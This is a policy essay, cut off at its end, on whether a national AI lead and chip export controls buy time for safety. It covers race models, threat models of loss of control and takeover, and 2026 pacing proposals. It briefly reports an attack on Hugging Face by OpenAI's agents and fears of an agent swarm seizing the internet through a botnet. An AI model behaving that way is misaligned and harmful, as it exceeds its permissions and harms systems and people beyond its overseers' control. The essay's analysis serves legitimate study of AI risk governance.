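The existential-risk case for chip controls depends on the assumption that a country well ahead of its rivals will slow down when its systems become dangerous. If it does, most measures that protect its lead also protect human survival. But if a lead encourages the country to press on and its rivals to chase it, any agreement between the national-security and existential-risk positions on chip controls is coincidental.

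### The argument and its weakest premise

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a version of the argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. "[A] healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote. The United States could "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid recursive self-improvement. The argument needs four premises:

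1. The leader is far enough ahead for the time to matter.
2. Rivals can't close the gap by theft, or end it by force, while the leader slows down.
3. More time for safety work would make the leader less likely to lose control of its systems.
4. The leader will spend part of its lead on that work, and not on staying ahead.

If all four hold, a longer national lead lowers existential risk. The fourth is the weakest, because the other three give the leader no reason to slow down. An official whose goal is relative power sees time spent on caution as lost, but a lead has very little value to someone worried about extinction unless the leader uses it for that caution.

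Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner simply assumed that Washington would care about safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Early in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. The administration also cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI, so in practice it treats the lead as a reason to be less cautious. A later government could behave differently, but Aschenbrenner's assumption has to hold for whichever government is in office when the dangerous systems arrive.

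The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for the second premise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the conclusions of the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that even with the security of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak at a similar rate today, so rival teams would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety research. He therefore rejects plans that put off this research until just before powerful AI arrives. If he is right, a country that wants to use its lead for safety has to start earlier.

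### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

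A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader will choose as much safety as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. When the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ* ÷ *e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1.

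If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The second team could overtake only by dropping its safety below 0.4. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.4, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking.

If the second team's capability rises to 0.85, the gap shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader tried to keep its safety at 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.75, which is worth far more to it than 0.4. The leader would respond by cutting precautions, and both would keep cutting until the leader's safety reached 0.1.

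These numbers support the argument that a lead buys time for safety, but only because the model assumes the fourth premise. A team in the model gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so once its victory is certain it puts everything it has left into safety. A government that wants the largest possible margin over its rival would not do this.

Enmity matters as much as the gap. With an enmity of 1, the same two gaps give a 60% and a 95% chance of disaster. A policy that doubles the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 leaves the leader's safety at 0.8. Chip controls could plausibly widen the gap while also raising enmity, since they cause distrust in Beijing.

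Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are random. The table uses these formulas with *µ* set at 2, so the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
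| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

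In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where anyone stands gains little on average from cutting them.

Later work narrows this result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that states may also discover they are far apart in capability and compete less. In their model, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer than keeping it private, except when a small advantage is enough to make victory very likely. They also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

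American officials may be wrong to assume that China is racing them to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little in China's public behaviour to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Outsiders could miss a secret programme, so China's public behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions. But if the United States acts as though a race is under way, China may feel compelled to join it.

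### When a lead or a safety improvement adds to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single contest. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete over many rounds and learn as they go. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up after each round. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, so both states would be safe if they each waited until then to deploy it.

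In this model, a lead can increase the risk of disaster. When one state is hopelessly behind, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest. But when enmity is high, a state that is only somewhat behind may deploy technology it barely understands, because it has no better chance of winning. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the weaker state catches up, the risk falls, because that state can now get the same performance more safely. Close races are more dangerous only when enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, although Hatz summarises the draft as a warning about closely matched rivals.

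This suggests that half-measures on chip controls could be the worst option if both governments see defeat as nearly as bad as a disaster. China would be far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to gamble. The inconsistent mix of policies that Rhodium Group expects would be such a half-measure. However, the model does not show whether a lag of about six months makes China a hopeless rival or a desperate one.

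Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is low, the leader is at level 2 and its rival is at level 1. If the most powerful version a state can build has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and if the rival catches up they deploy only the weaker version. If engineers reduce that chance to 16%, the powerful version is worth the risk at every stage, so both states use it. The chance that the race ends in disaster in this example then rises from about 4% to about 17%. Safety improvements beyond that point would reduce the chance of disaster, because both states are already taking the largest risk they can.

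A leader that uses its extra months to make a system somewhat safer may deploy it sooner as a result, which weakens the third premise of the lead-buys-time argument. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect *risk compensation*, and it is similar to drivers going faster once they have better brakes. The effect is less likely when states are very hostile to each other, because they are already willing to deploy their most powerful technology, so making it safer can only help.

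### What the models leave out

At best, the percentages show whether a change would raise or lower the risk, and including some of the factors the models omit could reverse even that. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or the capability gap between countries in the models' units.

Competition within a country also matters. In the Armstrong model, safety depends on the gap between the first team and the second. At present both are American companies, so holding back China doesn't widen that gap. It could still help if Washington used the national lead to make American companies slow down together, but the model doesn't include governments.

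The models also assume that teams know how dangerous their own systems are. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about this, in which case the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. A long national lead gives little protection if the leading company wrongly believes its system is safe.

Finally, both models assume that no one would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If enmity were that high, even a large lead might not make the leader careful.

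### Does caution cost days or years?

How much of its lead a country would have to give up for safety depends on which precautions it takes. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test models for dangerous abilities, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

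Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that delay, complexity and staffing would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

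Alexander equates a tenfold American advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules raised costs by 2%, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 times, and by his conversion the United States would lose three to six days. The estimate is rough, but even if the increase were ten times larger, the loss would be only one or two months. Alexander also thinks the rules might lengthen the lead, because they push companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies. He thinks selling advanced chips to China would shrink the lead far more than any safety rule now under discussion.

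Alexander's estimate is a good answer to anyone who opposes these particular rules for fear of China, but it gives less support to the argument that a lead provides time for safety. If caution causes a delay of a few days, the United States can be cautious with almost any lead and doesn't need export controls to make that possible. A long lead becomes important only if safety requires months or years of delay, and the rules he considers don't require a developer to wait. He notes that most people who do want a pause want China to pause as well.

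In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. It accepts the two assumptions that make such a race attractive: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and act to secure their own survival. It then argues that, on these assumptions, racing is self-defeating.

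The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see an American project near completion as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
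- The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and hardware and many researchers.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

In the third case, the extra time Aschenbrenner hoped for disappears. Espionage creates a similar problem for the United States, because China keeps pace if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to use force if they can't.

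The second danger is loss of control. A state would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved faster than rivals could respond, and such rapid progress leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system within the United States could escape the checks and balances that the project was supposed to defend. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

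They also argue that states are not bound to race. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, for example through a verifiable agreement, it would do better to hold back.

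Katzke and Futerman use game theory to model the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on states preferring that nobody build superintelligence over winning alone. If a government would rather win alone, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. People who think alignment is easy are more likely to prefer winning alone.

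The risk of war is the most doubtful part of the case. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously, but they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. If governments are that complacent, the United States might get further ahead without provoking an attack. But that complacency would also mean China is not racing very hard, so the United States would have less need to hurry.

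In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence but not a general technological advantage, which most American politicians want to keep. A country could restrict chip exports, adopt the rules that Alexander thinks would cost little, and still decline to start a crash programme. National security and existential safety conflict when developers' next system might be dangerous and the government has to decide whether to wait.

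The leader could also trade part of its lead for restraint by its rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Aschenbrenner proposed a less generous approach, in which Washington would negotiate from strength and then oversee an international safety regime. A rival might refuse such terms. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance.

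### Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts the possible responses by how much political will they require and estimates how much time each plan allows for safety work. He later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that labels its plans with the same letters. The descriptions of its Plans B to D below come from a summary by the website Timewell.

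| Plan | Who has to act, and the time available (Greenblatt) | Policy in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation: about 10 years | The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and check each other's compliance |
| B | The US government: 1–3 years | The United States sabotages China's AI development |
| C | The leading AI company: 2–9 months | The leader spends some of its lead on safety |
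| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Developers race at full speed |

A national lead matters most in Plan B, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. The US government secures the lead, by force if necessary, and makes American developers use it to work on safety. This requires enough political will to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones. Sabotaging a rival to secure the lead also creates much of the risk of war that Katzke and Futerman describe. A government willing to sabotage its rival but not to restrain its own companies would take on that risk without gaining any extra safety.

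In Plan C, the important lead is the company's own. An American developer that is two years ahead of every Chinese developer but two months ahead of its nearest American competitor has about two months for safety work, unless that competitor agrees to slow down too. In Plan D, the lead makes almost no difference to safety because nobody with authority is willing to use it.

Plan A depends least on a lead, because the time comes from an agreement. In the scenario, decisive action by both governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. According to Lawfare, both countries would be very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Armstrong and colleagues found that such openness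 makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team uses what it learns to decide how many precautions to drop. Under an agreement, each government would use what it learns to check that the other was keeping its promises.

The AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "The least bad plan we currently know of". Alexander, who supports the plan, admits in *Introducing Plan A* that it is a wish list that starts by assuming an America with more foresight and determination than usual. With that much political will, the two governments could create time for safety whichever of them was ahead. But if political will were as weak as Plan D assumes, even a lead of several years could be used entirely to build more powerful systems.

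## Would both framings limit a country's own AI developers?

A national lead in AI gives a country more time for safety only if its own developers slow down at some point. Export controls don't require them to, but domestic rules could. The mildest rules make developers report what they are building. Stricter ones let outsiders test the models, let a regulator block them, or make a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. The strictest cap or ban further progress. Someone who wants to protect a country from its adversaries has good reasons to support the milder rules, because a poorly tested or badly guarded model endangers the country that built it. The rules later in this list reduce the country's lead, and most of their support comes from people worried about extinction.

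### What the compute thresholds trigger

Lawmakers need a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone has tested them. They usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, and more of it tends to produce a more capable model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government, share the results of safety tests, and explain how they protected the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Washington's first rule for frontier developers therefore had a national-security basis, and it required them only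 to report information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military or national-security purposes.

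None of these thresholds forbids a training run, but two draft treaties would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

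The last column of the table gives the number of H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, that could reach each threshold in 90 days.

| Operations | Rule | What happens above the threshold | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | The developer reports its plans, security and test results | 32,500 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The developer reports incidents; large companies publish safety plans | 32,500 |
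| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces risks | 3,250 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Nobody may train the model | 325 |
| 10²² | MIRI draft | The developer needs approval and monitoring | 3 |

The remote-access rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company use about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre before the chips' exporter needs a licence. Each H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second, so 750 of them running at 40% of that speed would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. That is more than twice the MIRI cap, which the cluster would pass after 39 days.

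The American rule thus leaves Chinese companies free to do a training run that Scher and colleagues would forbid to everyone, including American companies. A cluster of 750 H100s is small compared with the frontier. It would need more than a year to reach the EU threshold and almost 11 years to reach California's, so it poses little threat to the American lead. But in a little over five months it could match the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier.

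Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and a cap that is too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms also let developers train a more capable model each year with the same compute, so the draft restricts some research on algorithms too. People could keep using existing AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect any rule based on a model's training compute to go out of date quickly. An AI system's capabilities also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. SB 53 partly takes this approach by including a revenue test. The approach works as long as only large companies can build dangerous models. If better algorithms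 let a small company build one, a rule based on company size would miss it, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably would too.

### Amodei's first essay and the White House's answer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a leading American AI developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company and its competitors "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with more capability but no worse aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

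His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae also points out that letting others check what a company does is not the same as slowing down, and that the steps that would slow Anthropic depend on other people.

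The second step could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court could treat an agreement between competitors to slow product development as an illegal restriction of output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in the existing exemption for joint research. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant a waiver. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported pacing but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. He also said that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness.

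President Trump rejected the idea within days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The administration has also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused one of Anthropic's founders of using fear to shape regulation in the company's favour. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the founders' worries were sincere.

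Trump and Bessent's argument depends on AI being extraordinarily powerful. If AI is so powerful that a Chinese lead would outweigh everything else, an American loss of control over it should be a serious danger too. Someone can consistently fear a Chinese lead and dismiss loss of control only if they believe alignment is easy, so that developers will be able to control such systems. They would have to argue for that belief separately.

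China's state-run *Global Times* was also suspicious. It described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US government had the opposite concern, that pacing would give away the American lead.

The administration did accept some of the milder steps. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company can stop cooperating if it finds an audit inconvenient, and the least cautious company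 is the most likely to do so.

### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called for a federal law with at least five elements and argued that states should be free to go further in most areas.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
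2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait considerably longer.
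5. **Pacing.** Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

An official who cares only about foreign threats could support most of the first three. The tests would concentrate on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so they would show which models could help an enemy. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it guards its weights as well as it claims, which matters because a theft could erase a lead overnight. Scott Alexander's estimate suggests that testing and reporting rules shorten the United States' lead by only days.

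The two framings diverge over the power to block a model. A ban on public release keeps a dangerous tool away from terrorists and foreign spies but lets the developer and the government keep using it. The company loses revenue, but the country loses little of its lead. A ban on training or internal use stops the work itself. For someone worried about loss of control, the second power matters more, because an AI can do damage before anyone releases it. Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model.

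Anthropic announced steps of its own along with the essay. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this rule an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary.

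Both framings can support that delay, up to a point. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, began moving over 100 more staff, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Isolation makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model and for the model to reach the outside world, though nobody has shown that it would contain a much more capable model.

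### What repeated waits do to a lead

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A waiting period after every new model could use up that lead if China doesn't slow down.

A wait sets a developer back by less than its full length, because the developer can keep working with its older models. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In a 90-day wait, the developer does as much work as it would have done in 60 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. In general, a wait of *w* days sets the developer back *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days, where *k* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. The table shows how many waits a developer could go through before losing each lead.

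| Length of each wait | 6-month lead, no work during waits | 12-month lead, no work during waits | 6-month lead, *k* = 1.5 | 12-month lead, *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13 | 26 | 39 | 78 |
| 60 days | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 90 days | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The 14-day rule uses up little of the lead in any of these cases. A 90-day wait could use up a six-month lead after two models in the worst case, or after six if the old model remains useful. As AI does more of the research, *k* may grow, so the same wait would take more of the lead just when the systems become most dangerous. Someone worried about extinction would welcome this, because development would slow most when there is most reason to slow it, but someone protecting the lead would see it as the worst possible time to lose ground.

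Waits can also overlap. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If all four had been powerful enough to need a 90-day wait, the waits would have mostly overlapped. A company that releases models this often would always do its research with a model about three months old, rather than lose 90 days for each release.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) assumes that every small improvement from January 2027 has to wait 60 to 90 days. His median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China lost no time, the delay to white-collar automation would use up between 30% and 80% of the lead, depending on how long the delay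 and the lead turn out to be. With 14-day waits, the two delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Lifland stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much the six-week postponement matters. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. They are measuring different things, because pretraining starts six weeks late but research continues in the meantime. Amodei himself expects smaller-scale work to make up part of the lost time.

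China would probably slow somewhat too, since its developers would have weaker American models to distill and, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds, less advanced algorithms to steal. A waiting period would slow China less than a pause, because it doesn't stop a company from selling the new model. A Chinese laboratory that rented or stole the model could use it for AI research while its American developer was still waiting. An official who agreed to the wait would probably insist on tight control over who could use the model during those months.

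To slow China, Amodei also supports the three chip bills in Congress, stronger protection against theft, and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express compares this plan with a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version of the race, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. This ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. The New Indian Express therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism is only partly fair, because export controls can work without changing what China wants, as long as they stop it from catching up during the slowdown.

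Even so, the plan allows little time. In his first essay, Amodei estimated that an extra "year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is one to four times as long as the lead he describes. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to widen its lead considerably or persuade China to slow down as well.

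### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though these limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

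The first principle concerns more than alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. Reporting or testing rules don't address this worry, because a model could pass every test and still be too capable for people to control.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Unlike training compute, perplexity measures something the model can do, so it captures improvements in algorithms. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between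 companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

OpenAI describes AI development as a commercial, national and human matter. It wants developers to keep competing for their companies and countries while they agree on common standards for superintelligence. Its statement gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law. Yet OpenAI ranks human control above winning, and would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up that control. Few national-security officials could make that commitment without knowing whether China had made it too.

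### Do these rules mainly help the leading companies?

Some critics think pacing serves the companies that propose it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush new companies, because only large, established ones can afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

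Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's voluntary steps are too easy. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its stock-market prospectus in October. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but does not accept that it shows much restraint.

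A law could fix most of what Tech Trenches objects to, because every company would have to wait the same amount of time and outsiders could enforce the wait. But a more demanding law might also do more to protect established companies from competition. Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue test, although a start-up would still face the full cost of complying once it grew. They could also let the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no company hires its own.

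Another objection is that a government could abuse the power to block training runs by punishing a company it dislikes or favouring its own military projects. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This risk matters to people worried about extinction because exempting a military project would defeat the purpose of the rule if that project were the most dangerous one.

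### From waiting periods to caps and bans

Many people who worry mainly about extinction consider a wait of 60 to 90 days far too short. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if Beijing were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

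MIRI's team is less enthusiastic about acting alone, although it proposes the strictest cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They want every country to stop, and admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. A pause by one country may help as an opening offer, but by their estimate it would not prevent superintelligence for long.

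Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first is about national security, and it would no longer apply if China paused too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with MIRI is mostly about whether China can be persuaded. Otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and China's agreement to pause wouldn't resolve that.

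The AI Futures Project has worked out several rules that are stricter than Amodei's but less strict than MIRI's:

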